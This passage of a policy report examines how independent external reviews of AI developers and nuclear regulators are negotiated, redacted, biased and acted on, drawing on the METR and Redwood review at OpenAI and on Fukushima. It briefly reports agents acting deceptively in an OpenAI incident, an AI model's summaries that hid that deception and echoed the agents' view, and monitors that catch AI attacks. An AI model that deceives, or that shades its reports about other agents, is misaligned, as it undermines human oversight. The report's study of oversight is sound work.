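In their first report to OpenAI, the researchers raised questions about how the company had built the data, and it invited them back for two days in early August. In their second report, they pointed out that the data were incomplete. OpenAI then invited them for two more days in mid-August and gave them another 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. It had chosen these with a much simpler search, meant to find every agent that had used the main communication channel. According to METR, the later visits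 substantially deepened the researchers' understanding, and they expanded and revised the report each time.

One of the researchers' corrections concerned a label that recurred in the agents' messages. They had taken it for a phase of a joint project, but on the third visit they learned that it was the name of a particular agent. If they had published after the first two days, OpenAI could rightly have asked for a factual correction, but only OpenAI would have had the evidence to know that one was needed.

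The extra days count in OpenAI's favour, since a company determined to conceal what had happened could have kept to the original two. OpenAI also shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and nine of its researchers spoke to the visitors in some depth. But the late transcripts show how much a review can depend on whether the team notices what is missing and whether the host agrees to provide it.

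Under the publication agreement, METR and Redwood could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other information that wasn't already public. The researchers' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the researchers paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model involved. The two sides tried to agree on how to describe each redaction. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it.

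The statement is valuable because the authors put their own reputation behind it. It would be even more valuable if they had been able to publish it without negotiating how to describe the gaps. Apollo's later terms with OpenAI are better in this respect because they let Apollo explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

In response to OpenAI's comments, which went beyond redaction, the researchers made corrections and edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Clearer writing helps everyone, but a change in emphasis can affect how many people see a finding, because far more people read the first page than a footnote on page 40. The report doesn't list the changes, so readers can't tell which were improvements and which were concessions.

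The authors admit in a footnote that thinking about future investigations affected their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They knew that their report might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents. They add that they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

Reviewers rarely disclose this, and doing so makes their factual claims easier to trust. It also reveals a kind of host influence that no contract can remove. The authors knew that OpenAI and other companies could decline to invite anyone next time, which gave them a reason to write a gentler report without being asked. METR praised the company's openness and called the exercise an excellent precedent. The praise may be deserved, but METR also had an incentive to encourage its host.

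As with OpenAI's embedded assessors, only a right of access that the host can't withdraw would remove this pressure.

The researchers also relied heavily on OpenAI's own model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse the material, because there was far too much for them to read themselves. OpenAI provided this service, worth an estimated $400,000, for free. METR found that the model's analysis often reflected the point of view of the agents it was analysing, and that one of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. The researchers checked what they could and warned that other errors probably remained. Future teams could compare the results with those from another developer's model, if the host's security rules allowed it.

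### The negotiations of October 2026

The promises AI companies made in September sounded as though they would prevent such problems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed a few days later that assessors should have "editorial independence".

As late as 5 October, both companies were privately seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people with knowledge of the talks who spoke to Reuters. Another person said that by 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved past that demand. The sources were anonymous, so outsiders can't check what the companies demanded or why Anthropic's position seems to have changed.

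Anthropic replied that the description wasn't accurate for all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, criteria and conclusions, and decided what to publish. With new evaluators, however, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the evaluators learned how its models operate and the two sides got to know each other.

Anthropic's concern is reasonable because newcomers are more likely to misunderstand its systems, but a right to correct facts would deal with their mistakes. A right of approval also lets Anthropic block findings that are accurate but unwelcome. The rule is hardest on new firms, which are least able to resist it because they need the contract more than established firms do and have less of a reputation to protect them. It could also affect Faculty, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator. Anthropic had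 said that the details of how Faculty would report its findings were still being worked out. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report.

OpenAI denied that it was seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. This is a narrower power, at least on paper. But in its reply, OpenAI did not say who decides what is confidential or which redactions count as "major". If OpenAI decides both, it can still remove a damaging finding by calling the evidence confidential.

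Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information in its report without the AI company's consent. Technology companies often use such clauses with their suppliers, and in most industries nobody would object. But in a safety review, nearly everything the team learns inside the company may be confidential, so the clause can let the company veto the report. To prevent this, the contract would need an exception for findings, with a separate procedure for the evidence behind them.

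Two other measures under discussion would address the companies' fear of leaks without giving them a say over the text. Company employees could watch evaluators at work, and nobody embedded at one company could work at a rival at the same time.

More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had signed a public letter in September in which evaluators asked for, at a minimum, independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. These demands depend on one another. An evaluator with full control over a report can still leave out a finding for fear of losing access, as Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, suggested to Reuters. She said evaluators know that their privileged access "comes at a cost".

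### One finding under three sets of rules

To compare the rules, suppose a team reviewing an AI company finds that the company's monitors raised 14 serious alarms at night in June. Five were not dealt with until morning because nobody on the night shift had the authority to stop an agent. The team concludes that night cover is inadequate and recommends giving the shift supervisor that authority.

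The company makes four objections. It says that one of the five alarms was a drill, and that the finding is unfair because a new rota started in July. It won't follow the recommendation because supervisors might stop valuable work by mistake. It also says that the number of alarms is confidential. The table shows what would happen if the company had agreed to the IAEA's rules, the UN's rules, or the terms that METR and Redwood accepted at OpenAI.

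| Objection | IAEA | Universal Periodic Review | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm was a drill | The team checks the records and changes "five" to "four" | The company can say so in its reply | The reviewers check the records and correct the figure |
| The new rota makes the finding unfair | The team can mention the rota and keep its conclusion | The company can explain this in its reply | The reviewers can keep their conclusion but may agree to give the rota more emphasis |
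| The company rejects the recommendation | It stays in the report, and the company decides whether to act | It stays in the report as "noted", with the company's reasons | The published terms don't require the company to respond |
| The number of alarms is confidential | The coordinator decides whether it belongs in a confidential annex | The company can't remove it from another member's recommendation | The company can redact it, and the reviewers can state whether anything important is missing |

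Under the IAEA's rules, the team controls its conclusion, but the company can ask for the whole report to stay restricted. Outsiders would then have only the press release, which might not mention the night shift.

Under the UN's rules, everyone could see that the company had refused, but there would be no team to count the alarms. Another member might know about the problem and raise it bluntly, or it might politely ask the company to "continue strengthening" its night cover, which the company would happily accept.

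Under the METR terms, the public report would probably say that "several" alarms waited until morning. Readers would learn about the weakness, and a note would show if a figure important to the conclusions was missing. They wouldn't know whether the paragraph about the new rota had been moved to the top because the company asked.

A contract for AI reviews could combine the best of these rules. The team would decide the conclusions, as in a nuclear review, and the report would print the company's refusal and its reasons, as the Human Rights Council does. The reviewers would disclose redactions and list any changes of emphasis the company requested. Both sides would agree on publication before the visit, as the NEA's hosts do, because a company that has already read about the four alarms has a strong reason to ask for more time.

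## Whether reviewers' nationality and culture bias their judgments

A host that can't delete a finding can still dismiss it by objecting to the reviewers' nationality. A Japanese regulator might say that Americans don't understand how Japanese officials reach agreement. An American AI company might say that European reviewers are biased against American companies. Some of these complaints will be fair and others will be excuses, so a secretariat needs a way to tell them apart.

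### Three problems called cultural bias

A reviewer might soften a finding because the host's government is friendly with her own, or harden it because the host is a rival. In both cases she may know how serious the weakness is, so the problem is more political than cultural.

A sincere reviewer can also judge unfamiliar institutions by those at home. A reviewer from a country where inspectors fine companies for every violation may report weak enforcement at a regulator that prefers to persuade them, without checking whether the companies fix their faults just as quickly. This bias sometimes helps the host, since a regulator with familiar forms and job titles may get credit for work it does badly.

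Reviewers can also misread people because of language or manners. A manager who says through an interpreter that a change "would be difficult" may mean it will never happen, and the reviewer may record that the manager is considering it. An engineer who speaks fluent English may seem more competent than a colleague who knows more.

These problems need different remedies. Excluding reviewers from countries allied with the host can reduce favoritism, but preventing misunderstandings takes better interpreters.

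### What a single score can't show

Statisticians can look for bias by treating each score as a sum:

score = host effect + reviewer effect + match effect + chance

The host effect is how good the host's practice is. The reviewer effect is how generous or strict the reviewer is with all hosts. The match effect is how much more generous or strict than usual the reviewer is with this particular host, and it would include any favour to an ally.

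Suppose host A deserves 6 points out of 10 and host B deserves 4. Reviewer R is generous and gives everyone an extra point. R's country is also an ally of A's, so R gives A one more. Reviewer S adds nothing. Leaving chance aside, they give these scores:

| Reviewer | Host A | Host B |
|---|---|---|
| R | 8 | 5 |
| S | 6 | 4 |

If R alone had visited A, the secretariat could not tell whether the 8 came from an excellent host, a reviewer who is generous to every host, or one who favours A in particular. S's score of 6 for A reveals a 2-point gap, but R might still be generous to every host. The secretariat therefore also needs their scores for B, which R gave a 5 and S a 4. The match effect is the difference between the two gaps: (8 − 6) − (5 − 4) = 1.

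The calculation doesn't show who is right about A. R may be favouring an ally, or may understand A better because the two countries have similar institutions. With only four scores, the extra point could also be chance. To be more confident, the secretariat would need several allies and several non-allies of each host, all judging the same evidence.

Nuclear reviews don't produce such data, because reviewers divide the modules among themselves and give no scores. The effect of nationality on these reviews is therefore unknown, and the best measurements come from other kinds of review.

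### How governments judge their friends

In the UN's Universal Periodic Review of human rights, many governments judge the same host, and each government judges many hosts. Terman and Voeten (2017) used this overlap in *The relational politics of shame* to analyse 41,066 recommendations from the first 20 sessions. They rated each recommendation's severity from 1, if it praised the host or asked for very little, such as sharing its best practices, to 3, if it asked the host to change its behaviour. Hosts accepted 96 percent of the mildest recommendations and 56 percent of the most severe.

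The researchers measured political closeness by how similarly two countries voted in the UN General Assembly. They allowed for each reviewer's usual severity and each host's usual treatment, as in the example above. Each pair of countries had met only once or twice, too few times to estimate a separate match effect for each pair, so the researchers looked for a pattern across all the pairs.

Governments were more likely to take part in reviews of countries they were close to, and were gentler when they did. An increase of one standard deviation in closeness lowered average severity by 0.13 points. This is a modest effect, equivalent to softening 13 out of 100 recommendations by one step.

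The effect can still be obvious in a single review. When Tunisia came up for review in 2008, 64 states spoke and more than 50 of them used their time to congratulate it. Japan, which gave Tunisia aid, called it a model of democracy. France, the former colonial power and also a donor, avoided the subjects of torture and freedom of expression.

Countries from the same region were also gentler with each other, by about 0.10 points. But when Terman and Voeten took General Assembly votes into account, the difference fell to 0.04. Region is a crude measure of culture, and countries may vote together because they share values. Even so, the drop suggests that much of the apparent sympathy between neighbours is political.

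Hosts were also more likely to accept recommendations from countries they were close to. Among recommendations similar in subject and severity, each additional standard deviation of closeness went with a 6 percentage point higher chance of acceptance. The difference was 8 points among the most severe recommendations. A secretariat that kept all of the host's allies off the team might therefore get a stricter report that the host found easier to reject.

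Favouritism can also affect which subjects reviewers raise. Terman and Byun (2021), in *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime*, used data from the same UN process and found that states tended to criticise adversaries on sensitive issues that threaten a government's power and legitimacy, but kept to safer topics with friends. Average severity could miss this, because a reviewer can be very strict about something that hardly matters to the host. In an AI review, a friendly team might make strict demands about record-keeping but never ask who can overrule the safety staff. A fixed list of subjects, like the IAEA's modules, would make such an omission easier to notice.

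The UN process is very different from a safety review, since delegates have about three minutes each and don't inspect anything. Nuclear reviewers have to justify each conclusion, which probably makes favouritism harder, although most of them also work for governments. The UN findings apply more directly to FATF's plenary, where governments settle disputed ratings.

### Experts who can adjust the result

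Specialists can show favour too when the rules leave room for judgment. The IMF and the World Bank jointly assess whether poorer countries can repay their debts. Their staff first classify a country's capacity to carry debt as weak, medium or strong. They then forecast its debt and growth, and compare the debt with a threshold, which can be 55 percent of national income if capacity is strong and 30 percent if it is weak. They also test what would happen in bad times. The rules then produce a rating of the country's risk of debt distress, but staff can adjust that rating.

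Researchers can therefore compare the official rating with the one the rules produce. Lang and Presbitero (2018), in *Room for discretion?*, did this with an internal dataset of every assessment of a low-income country from December 2006 to January 2015. Countries politically aligned with the institutions' major shareholders were more likely to have their ratings improved, especially in election years and when the rules did not produce a clear-cut result.

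The finding about borderline cases matters for safety reviews too, because a reviewer who would never lie about a clear failure may still judge an ally leniently when the evidence is unclear.

The working paper *The Geopolitics of Debt Sustainability Analysis* (Cheng, Rosendorff and Shim, 2026) extends the research to 1,013 assessments of 78 countries between 2005 and 2024. It found that, after allowing for economic conditions such as debt and growth, countries whose UN votes were further from those of the United States received worse ratings. Each extra point of distance raised the odds of a worse rating by about 80 percent. Ratings were also better for countries that received more American aid and worse for those that received more Chinese aid.

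Politics may not explain all of this. The researchers acknowledge that secretive governments might both get worse ratings and prefer to borrow from China. To test for this, they looked at a 2010 reform that raised China's share of IMF votes by 2.3 percentage points and slightly lowered the American share. They argue that most of the bias in ratings disappeared afterwards, but the estimated change was not statistically significant for any of their four measures of closeness to the two countries. The evidence of a change was stronger in the tone of the written summaries.

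Both studies measure how close the borrowing country is to the powerful members of the organisations that wrote the assessments, not the nationality of the staff who wrote them. Cheng and colleagues suggest that staff may have absorbed the interests of those members without any explicit pressure. A team of analysts from five continents could still absorb those interests if they all answered to the same managers.

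In both debt assessments and safety reviews, trained specialists apply a written method and use judgment. But debt ratings affect how much a country can borrow, and the two institutions that assign them are also lenders. The closest parallel in AI would be a secretariat that depended on one government for most of its budget and had to report on that country's companies.

### What individual reviewers notice

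Ship inspections provide some evidence on individual reviewers. European port inspectors board foreign ships to check whether they meet international safety rules, and can detain those that don't. The inspectors may be former captains, chief engineers, naval architects or radio officers.

Graziano and colleagues (2017), in *Port state control inspections in the European Union*, studied 32,206 inspections from 2014 and 2015 and found significant differences between countries in how often inspectors reported at least one fault or detained a ship. The make-up of the team was related to the number of faults and detentions. An inspector's professional background was related to the type of fault found, though not consistently.

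The differences between countries may not be cultural, since countries also have different requirements for becoming an inspector. The results on background suggest that a team of people with the same training may overlook the same things. The results come from inspectors with legal powers who check physical equipment, so they apply better to the technical parts of an AI review, such as the security of a data centre, than to how a reviewer judges a manager's independence.

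A medical experiment tested more directly whether a country's name changes a judgment. In *Explicit Bias Toward High-Income-Country Research*, Harris and colleagues (2017) asked 347 English clinicians to rate research summaries for strength of evidence, relevance, and how likely they were to recommend the research to a colleague. The clinicians rated the same summaries on two occasions, but the researchers had switched the source between a rich country and a poor one without telling them. Overall, the clinicians rated the same research as more relevant and were more likely to recommend it when it seemed to come from a rich country.

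The switch rules out the usual defence that research from rich countries is better. But the experiment is most relevant to the impressions reviewers form before a visit, because reading a summary takes a few minutes, while a reviewer who spends two weeks with a host has many chances to correct a first impression.

A secretariat could repeat this experiment at little expense in its training courses by giving every trainee the same invented self-assessment, and telling half of them that it came from Kenya and the other half that it came from Canada. If the trainees who were told Canada consistently gave better marks, the trainers could show everyone the results before anyone joined a real team.

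### The dispute over "Made in Japan"

People also use culture to explain why a host failed. The best-known dispute over such an explanation followed the March 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Japan's parliament set up an independent commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a doctor and former president of the Science Council of Japan. In his preface to the English edition of its 2012 report, Kurokawa called the accident "Made in Japan". He blamed habits such as reflexive obedience, reluctance to question authority and insularity, and wrote that other Japanese people in the same positions might well have done no better.

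The report itself had a more specific explanation. It blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the company that ran the plant.

Gerald Curtis, an American political scientist who specialises in Japan, objected in the Financial Times that blaming culture lets the people responsible avoid accountability. If anyone in Japan would have made the same decisions, no individual has to answer for them.

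Onagawa, another Japanese plant run by a different company, was closer to the epicentre of the earthquake and shut down safely. Its planners had taken the danger of a large tsunami more seriously and built it on higher ground. Both companies were Japanese, so national culture alone can't explain why one was better prepared. Culture may still have mattered, but the comparison suggests looking at the decisions each company made.

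Kurokawa's explanation is still worth testing, because deference could well stop a warning from reaching the people who need it. Reviewers could ask about the last ten times a junior engineer objected to a decision, what managers did each time, and what happened to the engineer afterwards. They could then ask the same at another company in the same country and at one abroad. If junior staff kept quiet at all three, the cause would more likely be something large technical organisations have in common than anything specific to Japan.

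A cultural explanation is useful when it identifies a habit that reviewers can observe and the host can change. For example, the host could have the most junior person speak first at safety meetings, or let staff take a warning directly to the regulator. An explanation that would fit any failure in the country equally well is only an excuse. The same applies when a developer blames Silicon Valley's culture for releasing a model too early. If a nearby rival held back a similar model, the reviewers should ask who made each decision and what information they had.

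Who offers the explanation also matters. A Japanese chairman could criticise Japanese obedience in words that would have sounded like prejudice from a foreign team. Foreign reviewers may therefore avoid the subject altogether, even when they have seen staff fall silent each time a director enters the room. They can report that silence without generalising about a nation.

### Remedies and their costs

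Choosing reviewers from several countries reduces the effect of any one reviewer's favouritism. If one of five reviewers scores a host 2 points too high, the average rises by 0.4. But if all five come from countries allied with the host's and each adds 1 point, the average rises by a full point, and adding more reviewers with the same bias won't lower it. The secretariat should therefore consider how the reviewers' countries relate to the host's, not just how many nationalities are on the team.

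Hosts take criticism from allies more seriously, so the secretariat could include one reviewer from an allied country but have someone else make the first judgment on the most sensitive subjects. The allied reviewer would then sign the agreed report with the rest of the team.

At least one reviewer should speak the host's language well enough to read original documents and notice when an interpreter has made an answer sound better. But people who know the language often studied or worked in the country, and may have friends there. The secretariat can reduce its dependence on them by hiring its own interpreters and having a second one check a few recorded interviews, if the interviewees agree.

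Shared scoring rules limit favouritism by making reviewers explain any departure from the expected result. But people can get around such rules, as the debt assessments also show. According to the Finance for Development Lab's *Lifting the hood of the LIC-DSF to revamp its accuracy and transparency*, countries are often classified using projections that can be manipulated. The Lab treats sharp changes in results around the thresholds as evidence of some manipulation. Similarly, an AI reviewer who had to fail any monitor that caught less than 95 percent of attacks could choose a test on which a friend's monitor scored 95.2 percent.

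The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends that debt assessments separate economic analysis from political judgment more clearly and adopt procedures for applying judgment. The IMF's *Review of Bank-Fund Debt Sustainability Framework for Low Income Countries* (2026) sets out the steps from data to mechanical signals, staff judgment and the final rating. It also proposes flagging how reliable each country's debt data are, partly so that staff treat countries more evenly. An AI review team could similarly record the result the rules give, its final result and the reason for any difference. After 20 reviews, the secretariat could check whether the adjustments tended to help hosts from particular countries.

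Scoring rules don't solve the problem of unfamiliar institutions, because the people who write the rules may be unfamiliar with them too. If they all come from countries with large, well-funded regulators, they may require a separate department for a task that two people handle well at a small regulator. They can avoid this by specifying the result they want, such as a response to every serious alarm within an hour, and letting hosts decide how to achieve it.

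In cross-reading, a colleague who did not attend an interview reads the draft and asks what evidence supports each claim. Nuclear review teams already do this to find errors. It would work better against bias if the reader came from a different legal system than the writer, because that person is more likely to ask why the absence of a department matters. Cross-reading should happen while the team is still on site and can ask the host any questions the interviewers missed.

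In blind second scoring, another reviewer scores the evidence without seeing the host's name or the first score, and the secretariat examines the disagreements. Suppose two reviewers score 40 items and disagree on six, and the first reviewer gives the host the higher score on five of the six. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, at least five would go in the host's favour about 11 percent of the time. One review will rarely prove bias, so the secretariat needs to keep the scores and combine them across reviews.

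The host's identity is easier to hide in a written policy than in an interview or a site visit. Hiding it is especially hard in AI, where an expert might recognise a company from the design of its monitoring system. Even if reviewers recognise the host, the second reader can score the material without knowing the first reader's score, which makes it harder for one to sway the other.

### What a mixed team has in common

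None of these remedies does much about a bias the whole team shares. Suppose that in the earlier example R and S both trained with host A's engineers, and S also gives A an extra point. R still gives A 8 and B 5, but S gives A 7 and B 4. The gap between the reviewers is 1 point for both hosts, so the scores no longer show a match effect. The secretariat would conclude that R is a little generous and that A deserves about 7, when it deserves 6.

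Reviewers from different countries can still share a bias if they share a profession. The regulators who visited China came from 17 states, but they did the same job and worked from the same IAEA standards. If regulators everywhere underestimate some danger, drawing the team from many countries adds little protection. A shared employer can have the same effect. A team from one evaluator might include people from six countries who all learned the same method and all know that their employer hopes for another contract.

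The secretariat should therefore choose reviewers from different professions and employers as well as different countries. In the supply-chain audits, teams with better training in audit skills reported more violations, which suggests that people from outside the field could help with proper training. An AI review might include an aviation accident investigator and a bank examiner, who would ask basic questions about alarms and authority that machine-learning engineers may consider too obvious to raise.

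### Nationality in AI reviews

Mixed teams are harder to recruit in AI, because a few countries and companies employ most of the experts. Even reviewers from Britain, Japan and France might all have worked for the same American developer and use the same British testing software. A ban on the host's nationals, like the IAEA's, would also exclude many of the best candidates for a review of an American company.

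Rivalry between governments is a bigger obstacle for AI reviews than it was for the mission to China, because an unreleased AI model is more valuable to a competitor than a nuclear regulator's inspection plans. An American developer would object strongly to a Chinese reviewer having access to its code, and a Chinese developer would object to an American. Such reviewers could still use files without technical secrets to examine how the company handles alarms and decides on releases. The secretariat should check any security objection, because a host could otherwise use security as a pretext for rejecting reviewers over their nationality.

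The international network of AI institutes has encountered the problem of language in its own tests. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes a joint exercise, led by Singapore's institute, that tested two publicly available models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The institutes used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about harms such as crime and invasion of privacy, and both people and an AI model judged the answers. The strength of the models' safeguards and the reliability of the AI judge varied between languages. The participants recommended translations that take account of local culture and clearer guidelines for human judges.

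The exercise shows that a test can change in translation even when the institutes agree on its purpose. A team that found a model safe in English could be wrong about how it behaves in Telugu, and an AI judge might not detect the error. But the institutes were examining models, so the results don't show whether evaluators from different countries would judge the same company differently.

People from different regions judge harmful text differently. For *D3CODE* (2024), Davani and colleagues asked more than 4,000 people from 21 countries to rate how offensive about 4,500 sentences were. The ratings differed substantially, and the differences were related to the raters' moral values. The raters were not professional evaluators, and offensiveness is more subjective than a factual question such as whether a monitor was switched on. The result matters most when a review team decides which outputs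 count as harmful. The team should ask people from the places where the product is used, and report their disagreements instead of averaging their judgments.

No published study seems to have had evaluators from different countries judge the same AI developer. The institutes could run one without visiting any company. Two reviewers from each of 11 institutes could score the same four invented case files, with the developer's stated country varied at random. The institutes could then use the 88 scores to compare disagreement within institutes to disagreement between them. If reviewers from the same institute disagreed as much as reviewers from different institutes, better training and clearer scoring rules would probably help more than adding another nationality to the team.

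## Whether external reviews find serious failures and change conduct

A review team with the right mix of people can still leave a serious danger in place. It may lack the evidence, fail to see what the evidence means, or soften its report. The host may also do nothing even when the team describes the danger plainly. Making the team more independent of the host would help with only some of these problems.

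### Why the effect is hard to measure

When reviews are by invitation, hosts that had one probably already differed from hosts that didn't, so comparing the two groups may not show whether reviews change conduct. A regulator that asks foreign experts to examine it is likely to have a director who worries about safety, and it might have done better than the others even without a review.

Organisers often point instead to how much of the advice hosts follow. When an IAEA team returned to Britain in 2024, it judged that the authorities had dealt with 19 of the 24 recommendations and 10 of the 19 suggestions from 2019, according to World Nuclear News' *UK strengthens nuclear regulation, IAEA mission finds*. ONR's *IRRS report highlights progress in nuclear and radiation safety in the UK* (2024) notes that the completed recommendations included all seven that concerned the nuclear regulator. CNSC's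 *2024 IRRS follow-up mission report* shows that Canada closed 12 of 20 items over the same five years. Spain did better, with reviewers accepting its work on 12 recommendations and 20 suggestions from 2018, according to World Nuclear News' *Spain has successfully enhanced regulatory framework, says IAEA*.

The IAEA's reviews of power plants have an even better record. By the follow-up visit, usually 18 months later, plants had resolved or made satisfactory progress on more than 95 percent of issues, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights effectiveness of peer safety reviews*.

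These figures are good evidence that hosts act on the reports, but weaker evidence about safety. "Satisfactory progress" includes unfinished work, and a recommendation to write a procedure counts as much as one to hire 50 inspectors. Hosts may also finish the easy items first. In Britain, the 2024 team found that some of the bodies involved could not recruit and keep enough specialists, and it recommended pay reform where needed, which costs much more than a new procedure.

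Accident records can't settle whether reviews work either, because serious accidents are so rare. Suppose a country has a serious nuclear accident once in 500 years on average, and reviews halve the risk. Across 50 countries over ten years, the chance of no accident at all would be 37 percent without reviews and 61 percent with them. A decade without an accident would therefore be weak evidence that reviews work.

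Most of the detailed evidence comes from investigations of disasters that followed a review. These cases show how a review can fail, but they make reviews look worse than they are because nobody investigates the accidents that reviews prevent.

### Six days in Tokyo

At the Japanese government's request, the IAEA sent ten experts from nine countries to Tokyo in June 2007 to review the regulation of nuclear power plants. André-Claude Lacoste, the head of the French regulator, led the six-day mission. Less than four years later, a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant.

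The host was the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA). The government had set it up in 2001 inside the Agency for Natural Resources and Energy, according to the IAEA's *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety*. The energy agency and its parent, the economy ministry, both promoted nuclear power. The IAEA's standards required a regulator to be effectively independent of any body that promotes nuclear power.

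The team described all this in its report, IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007), but still concluded that NISA was "effectively independent" of the energy agency, as the standard required. It reasoned that the law obliged the minister to put safety first if safety and promotion conflicted. As evidence, it cited the law and the ministry's strategic plan, but no decision in which safety had taken priority over promotion. It also suggested that Japan could make NISA's independence clearer in future legislation.

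The team was similarly mild about severe accidents. It reported that Japan had no legal rules for accidents beyond those its plants were designed to withstand, because the authorities thought preventive measures made the plants safe enough. Power companies prepared for such accidents voluntarily. The team suggested that NISA "continue to develop" a systematic approach to them. The high priorities listed in the executive summary included a staffing plan and frank relations with industry. They did not include this suggestion or the one about independence.

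The team had the impression that NISA directed and overruled the power companies instead of listening to them, and it encouraged more mutual understanding and trust. Five years later, the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (2012), the parliamentary inquiry that Kurokawa chaired, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*, it described the relationship between NISA and the plant operator TEPCO as "regulatory capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control.

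Both descriptions could be accurate, since a regulator can be overbearing about paperwork and timid about expensive safety work. But visitors notice the overbearing behavior much more easily, and the commission held 900 hours of hearings to establish the timidity.

### The follow-up that never came

Weeks after the mission, an earthquake struck the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, which the team had just visited. NISA also got a new director general that July, its fourth in under seven years, according to a list in *Requirement for Qualification and Expertise of Nuclear Regulatory Body* (Morimoto and Sawada, 2021). The IAEA's team had warned about such turnover and suggested that NISA rotate its staff differently, particularly its senior managers.

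*Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, a chapter from the Japanese government's inquiry into the disaster, reports that in August 2009 NISA invited the IAEA to return the following February. The two held a preparatory meeting in September, but in November NISA asked to postpone the visit, and the IAEA agreed. NISA said it was still drawing up wider reforms and expected more work on earthquake safety and on restarting Kashiwazaki-Kariwa.

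Officials who had been in charge were more candid with the inquiry. They said the earthquake had absorbed NISA's attention and the agency had not prepared properly to answer the IAEA's points. They had agreed to invite the team back only once they were confident they could respond to some extent, and they sent no further invitation before the tsunami in March 2011. Spain, whose first mission came a year after Japan's, had already invited its follow-up mission by then.

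The officials' reasoning is understandable, since a visit takes months of work and would have produced an embarrassing report. But a host that has done little can therefore postpone the visit that would reveal this, which keeps the host out of the completion rates.

IAEA experts sent to study the accident in 2011 wrote that NISA's independence was not clear from how Japan had managed the emergency, and that its role overlapped confusingly with that of the Nuclear Safety Commission, an advisory body. According to the IAEA, the 2007 mission had "already highlighted" both points. The Japan Times' *Time to give nuke watchdog teeth* (2011) also reported that the IAEA had given the same advice on independence four years earlier.

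This is fair on the confusion of roles, which was the subject of the 2007 team's first recommendation, but generous on independence. An official who read in 2007 that NISA met the standard, and that a law could one day make this clearer, had no reason to think anything was wrong.

The 2011 experts also found a failure that the 2007 team had not reported. In 2002 TEPCO had raised its estimate of the highest tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi from 3.1 to 5.7 metres. NISA never reviewed the new figure or the protection TEPCO added because of it, and the water in 2011 reached 14 to 15 metres. The 2007 team was reviewing the regulator, not the plant, so it had little reason to look for TEPCO's calculation. It came close to identifying the weakness behind this failure when it noticed that companies did not have to send NISA a separate report on their periodic safety reviews, and suggested that they should.

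The failure therefore had several causes. The team lacked evidence about the tsunami. On independence and severe accidents, it had the important facts but drew a mild conclusion from them. Its report doesn't show whether the reviewers believed this conclusion or were being polite. The host then did too little in response to even this mild conclusion.

Reviewers who cared less about staying on good terms with Japan might have turned the two suggestions into recommendations. But preventing the delay would have required a follow-up date that the host could not cancel. Even with both changes, the accident might still have happened. Morimoto and Sawada, who hold NISA primarily responsible, think stricter rules on long power cuts might not have prevented it, although the rules could have helped the operators respond.

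Japan replaced NISA in 2012 and invited the IAEA again. The 2016 mission found that the new regulator had demonstrated independence and transparency, according to IAEA (2016), but told it to improve its inspections. Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator who assisted the team, said that the 2007 mission had also raised the problem with inspections and that Japan had never acted on it (*IAEA*, 2016, a Phys.org news story). This time Japan did act, and a later team found stronger inspections, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA notes strengthened safety inspections in Japan*. The reviewers gave much the same advice on inspections both times, but the second mission came after a disaster and a change of regulator.

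### An A for safety culture

TEPCO had its own outside review before the accident. In autumn 2008 the World Association of Nuclear Operators, through which power companies review one another, sent experts from six countries to TEPCO's headquarters. According to the government inquiry, they found five areas to improve. One was safety culture, or how seriously people in the company take safety. TEPCO had no policy document that clearly defined it, and employees understood it in different ways.

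TEPCO responded by writing seven principles of safety culture, distributing a booklet about them and running training sessions with case studies. In October 2010, five months before the tsunami, a follow-up team gave safety culture an A, the top grade, which is for problems that a company has solved or will soon solve. The other four areas got a B.

The grade may have been accurate about everything the team looked at. The reviewers praised the principles, the activities built into daily work, and awards for employees who took part. Those are signs that a company is promoting safety culture, but they don't show what its managers do with a warning that would be expensive to act on.

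The reviewers' main fault was failing to see how little their evidence could prove. They worked in the same industry as TEPCO and could expect visits from its experts in return, so independence from TEPCO might have helped somewhat. It would probably have helped more to ask when TEPCO had last spent a large sum on a danger that no regulator had told it to deal with. A team reviewing an AI company could ask when it last delayed a release because of such a danger.

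Morimoto and Sawada contrast Japan with Sweden, where an invited review went much better. In July 1992 a valve opened by mistake at the Barsebäck nuclear plant. The escaping steam tore off insulation, which partly blocked the inlet of an emergency cooling pump. No country had considered this possibility in its safety reviews.

The accident caused no disaster, but the director of the Swedish regulator, SKI, had carried out the safety review before the plant was built, and he asked the government to have outsiders examine whether SKI was competent. The team included former executives of the American regulator, people from nuclear regulation in France and Finland, and Swedish experts in aircraft safety. It judged SKI's work to be high quality but found that many of its procedures were unwritten. SKI then developed a quality management system.

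SKI was a nearly ideal host for an invited review, because its director told the reviewers where his agency had failed. The case shows that an invited team can change how a regulator works when the person in charge wants to know what is wrong, though nobody can say whether the new system prevented an accident.

### How the Monetary Fund missed the financial crisis

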